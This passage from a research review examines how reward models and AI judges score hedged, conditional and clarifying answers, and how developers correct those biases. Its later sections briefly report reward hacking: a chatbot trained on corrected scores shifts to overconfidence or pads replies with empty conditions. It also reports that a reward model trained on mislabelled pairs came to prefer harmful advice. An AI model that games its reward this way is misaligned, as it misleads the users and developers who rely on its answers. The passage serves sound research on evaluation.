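| Reward model | Right answer plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer hedged, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 74.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 74.5% |
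| Skywork, Llama 8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 72.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 59.5% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 49.1% |

On average, the hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork model based on Llama led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time, yet it scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one less than half the time. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least because it was already near chance when the answers were plain.

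The models also tended to prefer a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. The two Skywork models with the strongest preference chose the hedged version only about 5% of the time, and the OpenAssistant model chose it 34% of the time. These percentages are a poor measure of the penalty's size, because the two answers were identical apart from the hedge and even a tiny penalty would decide nearly every comparison. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, because there the penalty had to outweigh the higher score the model gave for being right.

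The subject of the question mattered too. AllenAI's model chose the hedged wrong answer 6% of the time in maths but 63% of the time in general knowledge. A penalty for hedging in one subject therefore doesn't predict how the model would score hedged advice about a lease, let alone conditional advice.

The prefix in this experiment expresses the adviser's doubt without naming a circumstance that the answer depends on. It is also written in the first person, and first-person hedges made users less keen on the system in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Each benchmark question has one fixed answer, so the correct answer could not have depended on a condition.

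Whether a conditional answer should rank above a direct one would depend on the prompt. A reward model could err by penalizing an answer for including a condition that the prompt leaves open, or by rewarding it for including one that the prompt has already settled.

### Removing a hedge from the score

The correction in the table's last column works inside the reward model. Before giving a score, the model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Fein and colleagues changed the activation in four steps:

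1. They recorded the model's activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers.
2. They subtracted the average plain activation from the average hedged one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, p, that represents hedging.
3. For each new answer with activation h, they measured how far h extends along p and subtracted that part, so that h′ = h − (p·h)p.
4. They calculated the score from h′ instead of h.

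In a toy version, an activation has two numbers. The first measures an answer's content and has a weight of 2, and the second measures hedging and has a weight of −3. A plain answer with activation (1.5, 0) scores 3, while the same answer with a hedge has activation (1.5, 1) and scores 0. The correction sets the second number to zero, so both answers score 3.

In the real models, the correction reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to about zero, but hedges still affected the scores. A model that had ranked the plain answers correctly still usually scored the right answer higher without a hedge. When a model had ranked them wrongly, it scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The corrected scores therefore partly reflected how well each model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

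On RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% both before and after the correction. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the answers in that test on which the original and corrected models disagreed. It rated the answers that the corrected models preferred as expressing more uncertainty, so the hedging direction was not specific to the phrase used to find it.

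The same direction, p, could show whether a reward model treats a condition as a hedge. Researchers could compare how far the activations for a hedged reply and for "sign the lease if your largest client renews" extend along p. If the distances are similar, the model is probably penalizing the condition as a hedge, and the correction should raise the conditional answer's score. If not, any penalty for conditions has another cause, and this correction would not remove it.

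### Labels for confidence

An adviser can also express doubt as a confidence rating. Leng and colleagues (2025) attached ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how reward models scored them. Fein and colleagues, who adapted this method, cite the work as evidence that reward models are commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Their own version used the labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some models favoured particular numbers on a scale. For each right answer, they noted which label scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should favour "high" on questions it can answer and lower labels on those it can't. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's own success was 0.35 for the best model, Skywork's Llama version, and zero for OpenAssistant's.

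Removing the directions that represent these labels raised the correlation for Skywork's 8B Qwen model from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for the two Llama-based models, in one case from 0.35 to 0.13. The correction apparently discarded some useful information in the Llama-based models' response to the labels. Removing any effect of a condition from a reward model's scores could do similar damage, since a good reward model's scores should depend on whether the condition is relevant.

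### Confident wording in longer answers

In Fein and colleagues' example, the hedge takes up seven of the eleven words. In real advice, a condition is often a single clause in a reply of several paragraphs, so tests on longer answers may better show how reward models score conditional advice.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested the OpenAssistant model) introduces such a test, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for assertive wording. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a language model make the worse answer sound more assertive and the better one less so, while changing as little else as possible. They then counted how many of a reward model's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

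Three reward models appear in both studies. In Fein and colleagues' test, the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy gives the smallest share of correct verdicts that the hedge could have reversed.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts reversed by the "not entirely sure" prefix | Correct verdicts reversed by assertive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | At least 37% | 6.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | At least 30% | 7.0% |
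| AllenAI, Llama 8B | At least 30% | 20.7% |

Both Skywork models were far less sensitive to wording in the longer answers. The other four reward models in JudgeBiasBench changed between 19% and 28% of their correct verdicts. JudgeBiasBench attributes Skywork's better results to its larger and more carefully filtered training data.

How the researchers built the test may explain some of the difference. A less assertive answer need not contain a hedge, so many pairs may have only compared plain wording with emphatic wording. The researchers also discarded pairs in which a stronger language model no longer rated the better answer higher, which could have removed pairs where the rewriting made an answer seem evasive. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that Skywork's models don't penalize hedges, but they suggest that the 22.6-point drop is a poor estimate for a full-length reply.

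JudgeBiasBench also tests concreteness by adding specific details, such as figures and technical terms, to the worse answer. This reversed between 8% and 38% of the reward models' correct verdicts. Reward models might also favour conditions that name a particular fact, such as "if your largest client renews by March", whether or not the fact is relevant. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a bias towards vague answers, which seems to conflict with this result, but they varied the number of general claims rather than the amount of technical detail.

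*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats hedging and confidence as separate attributes that can influence a reward model's score. Its method estimates which attributes matter most in a new dataset and adjusts the model accordingly. The main results measure the combined effect of several adjustments, so they don't show how much the models penalized hedges.

### Older and newer AI judges

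*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that tone strongly affected some older AI judges, even though a judge can be told what to look for and so should be less sensitive to tone than a reward model. In one test, a judge saw a question, an answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plainly worded, 90% when they included an emphatic phrase and 48% when they included a hedge. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 95% of the plain answers and 92% of the hedged ones.

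These judges had the correct answer in front of them, so they had no reason to infer the truth from tone. The paper also reports that human judges based their verdicts on correctness and were not biased against hedges. An AI judge can therefore penalize a hedge when people doing the same task would not. However, checking an answer against a key is very different from choosing between two pieces of advice, where the raters in earlier sections slightly disliked hedges.

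The judges in JudgeBiasBench varied even more widely. Rewriting answers to sound assertive reversed 6% of correct verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge. General-purpose models that reason before answering did best, and specialist judges generally did worse.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer models on 500 factual questions about common misconceptions. The right answer was always hedged ("It is possible that...") and the wrong one always assertive ("It is definitively established that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Gemma 4 and 92.4% for gpt-oss-120b.

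The judges did not compare plain versions of the same answers, so the exact number of errors caused by wording is unknown. But the judges made few errors overall, so wording can have misled Claude on at most 1% of the questions and the other two judges on less than 8%. When Yin and colleagues warned the judges about confident wording, the other two made about half as many errors, which suggests that wording caused a substantial share of them. Invented citations were much more misleading. When the wrong answers included them, Claude's accuracy was 78.8% and Gemma's was 51.0%.

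A judge that has the correct answer to a factual question can score responses without regard to tone. A question about the lease gives it less to check, because it has no way to determine whether a stranger's client will renew. It might then rely more on tone, as participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment did when they never learned whether their adviser was right. These benchmarks can't rule that out because they use questions whose better answer is already settled.

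### Replies to underspecified questions

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the form of a branching answer. They sorted replies to underspecified questions into those that answered several interpretations and those that asked for clarification. An AI judge scored each reply separately out of 10. Multi-interpretation answers averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

A reply that covers several cases can therefore score well. But the comparison didn't include replies that picked one reading and answered it confidently, and those could score higher or lower than 8.48. The researchers also sorted existing replies instead of rewriting one reply in two forms, so the replies may have differed in quality. The test dates from 2024, so its result may not hold for current judges.

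The 1.54-point gap may have the same cause that Zhang, Knox and Choi suggested for human raters, which is that a rater can't see the better reply a question would lead to. A conditional answer partly avoids this problem because it includes advice the judge can assess immediately.

Clarifying questions also did badly in WildBench, a benchmark in which AI judges compare models' answers to real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the 50 requests most likely to divide people. Eight were underspecified, and in six of those, one model asked for clarification instead of answering. The clarifying reply lost five of the six comparisons. Six cases are too few to establish a bias, since even odds would produce five or more losses about 11% of the time.

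Their results on refusals suggest how a judge might treat an adviser who won't commit. When the judge compared two refusals, one that suggested a solution won 74% of the time and lost 22%, while a plain statement of being unable to help lost 71%. Most of the requests were harmful, so the parallel with advice is loose. Still, "I can't advise you without knowing whether your client will renew" resembles the replies that lost, while a branching answer gives the owner something to do whether or not the client renews.

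On MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed about which answer was better, the judge also named a winner instead of declaring a tie 74% of the time, almost the same as the 73% on pairs where they agreed. If raters were evenly split between "sign" and the branching reply, such a judge would probably still pick one, and a benchmark built on its verdicts would count the other form as a failure.

### Penalties for length

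A reward model could also mark branching answers down for their length rather than their conditions. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length using school maths problems. They compared wrong solutions of about 180 words with correct ones of similar length, then with padded versions of the correct ones that averaged 477 words.

Padding the right solution raised accuracy only for the OpenAssistant model, from 50% to 84%. Accuracy fell for all four newer models, from 81% to 56% for the AllenAI model and by 7 to 14 points for the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers who tried to remove the old preference for long answers overcorrected.

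Other evidence shows that newer reward models still favour longer answers. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one had at least as much formatting. Five reward models scored the shorter answer higher in only 33% of pairs on average. One of them, a 1.7B model from the same Skywork series, did so in 23%. Even the Skywork model based on Llama, which penalized padded maths, tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2.

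Differences between tasks probably explain some of this conflict. A maths solution is complete once it reaches the answer, so further explanation is padding. A longer answer to an open-ended request often includes more useful material, and a reward model may learn to favour length even when people don't. A question about a lease is closer to an open-ended request, so a branching answer's length might help it more than hurt it.

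*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effects of padding and completeness separately on five AI judges. Three preferred answers with added filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. But when the shorter answer was cut off and the longer one was complete, all five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. If an answer included a second branch for the client not renewing, a judge would presumably rate it as more complete only if it treated non-renewal as a real possibility, and would otherwise treat the branch as filler.

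Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, had language models write pairs of sound and harmful advice, matched for length and hedging, in eight areas including careers, finance, law and medicine. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the sound advice higher in all 799 test pairs. It can therefore judge advice by its content when length and hedging don't differ, at least when the alternative is harmful.

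They also showed that such a model can easily learn a new preference. After training on 1,000 pairs that labelled the harmful reply as better, all from medicine or all from finance, it preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of pairs from the other seven areas. A dislike of conditions might spread in the same way. For example, if raters were impatient with conditional medical advice, their labels could lead the model to give a conditional reply about a lease a lower score.

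## Can rating be changed so that useful conditions are not marked down?

Rating can probably be changed so that useful conditions are not marked down, because several changes to how developers judge answers have made models handle uncertainty better in experiments. Developers can show raters what happens after a reply, tell raters what to credit, or score forecasts against actual events instead of opinions. Each change has a drawback, and some could teach chatbots to add unnecessary conditions. The experiments tested clarifying questions, medical hedges and probability forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence that these changes would protect conditional answers.

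### Judging a reply by what follows it

Because raters usually can't see the reply that a clarifying question leads to, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose letting the conversation continue before anyone judges it. Their labelling has five steps:

1. Several raters receive the same question, and each has their own reading of it. One takes "football" to mean the American game and another takes it to mean soccer.
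2. The model writes several candidate replies, including a direct answer and some clarifying questions.
3. Each rater answers the clarifying questions according to their own reading, and the model then gives each of them a final answer.
4. Each rater checks whether the answer they ended up with is the one they wanted.
5. The reply that satisfies the most raters wins. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tie, the direct answer wins, because the question costs the user an extra turn.

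The experiment used language models as raters. The researchers took short factual questions that several people had already answered, and treated each distinct answer as the one a simulated user wanted. They trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and rise when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer others.

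| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on labels from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, trained on labels from later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

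The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million preferences about single replies. Training with it helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, while training with labels from later turns improved all three. This supports the argument that judging one reply at a time hides the value of a good question.

The scores may exaggerate how much asking helps. Models that always asked also did better on unambiguous questions, where there should have been nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have given hints.

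The same idea could correct for raters who picture different situations, so that a condition loses only when it makes no difference. Suppose ten raters compare "sign the lease" with the branching reply, and each then turns over a card showing what the client decided. On six cards the client renewed, and on four the client left. "Sign" was good advice for six raters and the branching reply was good advice for all ten, so the branching reply wins. If the client had renewed on all ten cards, the replies would tie and "sign" would win under the tie-breaking rule.

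Zhang, Knox and Choi did not test this version, and left replies that cover several interpretations to future work. It would also cost more than ordinary labelling, because each question needs several raters and, for the lease, the raters would have to simulate months of the owner's future instead of one more message.

### Telling raters what to credit

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when raters disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, developers should improve the rating task. In their view, training a model to suit each group makes sense only when the groups really want different things. One way to improve the task is to give raters written criteria. Instead of asking which lease reply is more helpful, a developer could ask whether each reply tells the owner what to do if the client leaves.

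Medicine has the most developed criteria of this kind. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, graders check each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the qualities these criteria cover. Accuracy includes signalling uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, and context awareness includes asking clarifying questions when necessary. Completeness covers important next steps, so a reply could earn credit for including a second branch, although the list doesn't explicitly mention conditions.

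Developers can also train a model on such criteria by giving it points for each one it meets. In an example from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a user wanted a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The original model lost 10 points for claiming that the tea worked as well as antidepressants. The trained model avoided that claim. It gained 8 points for explaining that saffron may support mood but isn't a sufficient treatment by itself, and another 7 for discussing the clinical trials while preserving their uncertainty.

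These points reward advice that is uncertain but specific. A reply that merely opened with "I'm not sure" would have avoided the 10-point penalty but earned neither bonus. But the researchers chose this case to show their method succeeding, so it doesn't show how often the training produced needless hedges elsewhere.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) deals with missing facts more precisely. Before scoring a case, graders would decide which facts the model must ask for and which are merely useful. On the rubric's five-point scale, a model that misses an essential fact, or asks for it too late to affect the decision, gets a 2. A model that asks for every essential fact but prioritizes its questions badly gets a 3. A good request counts even if the patient can't supply the answer.

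For the lease, the client's renewal would be essential and the firm's plans for decorating the office would not. A grader working from such a list would be less likely to dismiss "if your largest client renews" as evasive. But someone who understands commercial leases has to write the list, and each kind of case needs a different one. The clinical rubric credits replies that ask for facts, so a developer would have to extend it to replies that state the fact as a condition.

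OpenAI gives broader guidance in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

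The guidance on ambiguous requests is more relevant to conditional answers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it as telling the model to cover all its bases if possible and seek clarification as needed. The branching lease reply covers both cases. Under the new version, models should also consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, without making the decision for them. An adviser does this by pointing out that the client might leave and then letting the owner choose.

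In an earlier version of its Model Spec, which Mowshowitz outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI already instructed models to state assumptions, ask clarifying questions when appropriate and express uncertainty. These instructions were "guidelines", the weakest kind, which the context of a conversation can override.

OpenAI says the Model Spec is a target that it trains models toward and evaluates them against, but acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A published aim can change how raters or AI judges treat conditions only if they apply it when they compare answers, and a tired rater who has read "cover all bases" may still choose the shorter lease reply.

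### Scoring forecasts against events

When an event settles the question, developers can score the answer against the outcome instead of asking raters. For example, if a model estimates a 60% chance that a client will renew, its score depends on whether the client renews.

The way predictions are scored can affect how confident a model learns to sound. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If a client has a 60% chance of renewing, the model does best by always predicting a renewal, and it gains nothing by saying "60%" instead of "certainly". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that this kind of training will make models overconfident.

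Proper scoring rules solve this problem because forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the Brier score as the most common example, the same score that distinguished the two stock advisers in an earlier section.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes a simple reward that has the same effect. The model picks an outcome at random according to its own stated probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus the stated probability of that outcome if the pick is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives a renewal 90% when the true chance is 60%. When it picks renewal, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3, so training lowers the 90%. At 60%, the average reward is zero and training stops lowering the probability. On average, training with this reward changes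 the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score, at half the strength.

A proper score can also distinguish useful conditions from useless ones. Suppose again that the client has a 60% chance of renewing, and that the model forecasts whether the lease will work out. The table compares the scores of an unconditional forecast and a conditional one. The conditional forecast is scored only on the branch that happens, and lower scores are better.

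| Forecast | If the renewal matters (true chances 90% and 40%) | If it doesn't (70% either way) |
|---|---|---|
| "70%" | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "90% if the client renews, 40% if not" | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The condition improves the score by 0.06 when the renewal matters and worsens it by 0.06 when the renewal doesn't matter. Adding an irrelevant condition but forecasting 70% in both branches would leave the score at 0.21. So training on this score doesn't reward a model for an empty "it depends", and penalizes it for inventing a difference between the branches.

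Experiments so far have trained models on forecasts without conditions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with five proper scoring rules on yes-or-no questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead. In theory all five rules reward honesty equally, but the resulting models forecast differently. The model trained on the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The model trained on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, had the smallest average gap between its stated probabilities and how often events occurred.

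*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports other encouraging results. A 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. In separate research, adding the Brier score to a reward for correctness improved both accuracy and calibration. The review also notes that the outcomes of old events may be included in a model's initial training data, in which case a good score reflects memory.

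Questions about strategy seldom produce a usable outcome. If the owner signs, nobody finds out how the firm would have done with a one-year lease. *Narrow Decision Models* gives a similar example of a message sent to one department. Sending it shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been right. The lease also runs for three years, while the news questions resolved within about three months. People could also disagree about what counts as success, since a firm might survive an expensive lease or fail for other reasons.

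Even a clear result is weak evidence of whether a single piece of advice was good. According to the review, about 30% of the events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance don't happen. Developers would need results from many similar decisions to judge the advice.

Another option is to score the parts of the advice that can be checked against what happens. "Will the client renew by March?" will have a clear answer within months, and so may "Will the firm fill the office by June if the client renews?" Training on these scores would teach a model to choose informative conditions and give honest odds. Somebody would still have to judge whether "ask for a one-year term" was good advice for the case where the client does not renew.

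### When to ask and when to branch

A model that learns to value missing facts also needs to know when to stop asking for them. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose a method called REVOIR that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. It works while the model is answering and requires no new training. At each turn, the model:

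1. lists several things the user might want, with a weight for how likely each one is;
2. imagines how the user would respond to each possible question, and how good its own answer would then be;
3. subtracts a cost for the words that the user has to read and write;
4. asks the best question if the result beats answering now, and otherwise answers.

The calculation is close to the earlier one for the lease, where the condition was worth 32 to the owner, so a question about the renewal is worth asking if it costs the owner less than 32. If the owner could sublet the rooms at a profit, the question would be worth nothing. A method that selects questions only to reduce uncertainty would still select it, because the client's decision would be just as uncertain.

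Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, the benchmark of ambiguous questions from the first section, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many good answers as REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, because answering first and being corrected often took less effort than asking first.

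The second test was a simulated kitchen, where a model had to prepare meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model that the benchmark's developers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. As their reasoning effort increased, models did not get better at asking questions and generally asked fewer, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing an answer.

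These results come from simulated users, though people's decisions about whether to accept an answer matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and simulating several users, questions and answers before each reply takes extra computation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared asking a clarifying question with answering, and did not treat a branching answer as a separate option. Their scoring might even have discouraged branching, because the AI judge compared each answer with the one reading the user had in mind and checked its relevance. It could have marked down a branch that addressed a different reading.

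The same reasoning can still show when a branching answer would be better. If the owner already knows what the client has decided, a question and a branching reply both lead to the right decision, and the choice depends on whether reading a second branch is more trouble than answering the question. If the client is still deciding, only the branching reply helps. But one yes-or-no fact requires two branches and five such facts could require 32, so an adviser who needs many facts that the user already knows should ask for them.

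### Corrections that move the bias

Developers can also correct the reward model without changing the labels, as Fein and colleagues did by removing the direction that represents hedging. The danger is that a chatbot trained on the corrected scores will find another way to earn high scores.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show this happening with length. They trained a small Llama model using the Llama-based Skywork reward model and subtracted points for long replies. The replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

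The experiment measured expressed confidence and did not count conditions, but a length penalty would also hurt branching answers directly. The milder penalty was 4 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The branching lease reply is about 20 tokens longer than "sign the lease", so it would lose an extra 0.8 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this would lower its relative score as much as if 69% of raters preferred the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. A developer who only wanted to stop chatbots from rambling could therefore strongly penalize a second branch without meaning to.

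Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test of the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can rule out such side effects. Training changes what the chatbot writes, so it may produce answers unlike those in the set. For example, a developer might remove a penalty for conditions and confirm that "sign if your largest client renews" now scores as well as "sign". The trained chatbot could then start adding five conditions to every reply, and the test didn't include replies like that.

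The researchers recommend that developers use the corrected scores to train models or select answers, starting from at least two different models, and then report changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had gone away rather than shifted elsewhere. Some of those corrections may still have worked.

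Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer corrects several biases at once. It identifies which patterns inside a reward model correspond to named attributes, including length, confidence and hedging, then changes the weights that turn the model's internal numbers into a score. In the toy reward model from the previous section, a hedge had a weight of −3. A half-strength correction would change the weight to −1.5 and a full one to zero. For a given direction, a full-strength correction gives the same scores as Fein and colleagues' method. BiasReducer also makes the strength adjustable, within a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on known preferences, and selects which attributes to correct for each new set of answers.

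Combining several corrections raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 6.9 to 18.0 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots with a corrected reward model, which is closer to what Lamparth and colleagues recommend. One of them, Qwen3-4B, averaged 274 words per reply before training, 331 after training with the original reward model, and 285 after training with the corrected one. An AI judge also rated the answers slightly higher in quality and less flattering when the chatbot was trained with the corrected model rather than the original.

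The main tests of the trained chatbots did not measure confidence, the attribute to which the bias moved in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. BiasReducer also selects corrections by how strongly an attribute is related to the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred. If developers added "contains a condition" to its attributes, it might weaken a reward model's justified preference for relevant conditions along with any unjustified penalty for them.

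### The risk of empty conditions

Rewarding chatbots for including conditions could fill their answers with phrases like "it depends on your circumstances". The best available evidence of this problem concerns clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained a Llama 2 model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. It asked 56% of the time, close to the 60% of test questions that were ambiguous, but it often asked about the wrong ones. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

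It did somewhat better at recognizing when a direct answer would be both appropriate and correct (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices). So the model learned something about when its answers would be correct, but very little about which users needed to be asked a question. A chatbot rewarded for including conditions might similarly learn how often to include them before it learns which answers need them.

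Raters and reward models may fail to mark down irrelevant conditions or vague answers. The business students in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment approved of scenarios that had no bearing on demand, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers more than people did. If raters were given only a general instruction to reward replies that "acknowledge what the answer depends on", a vague reply could easily qualify.

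Specific criteria are harder for an unhelpful answer to meet. For the lease, a rubric could give 5 points for naming the client's renewal and 5 more for saying what to do if the client renews and what to do if not, and deduct 5 for any condition the owner has already settled. "It depends on your circumstances" would then score 0, and the branching reply would score 10.
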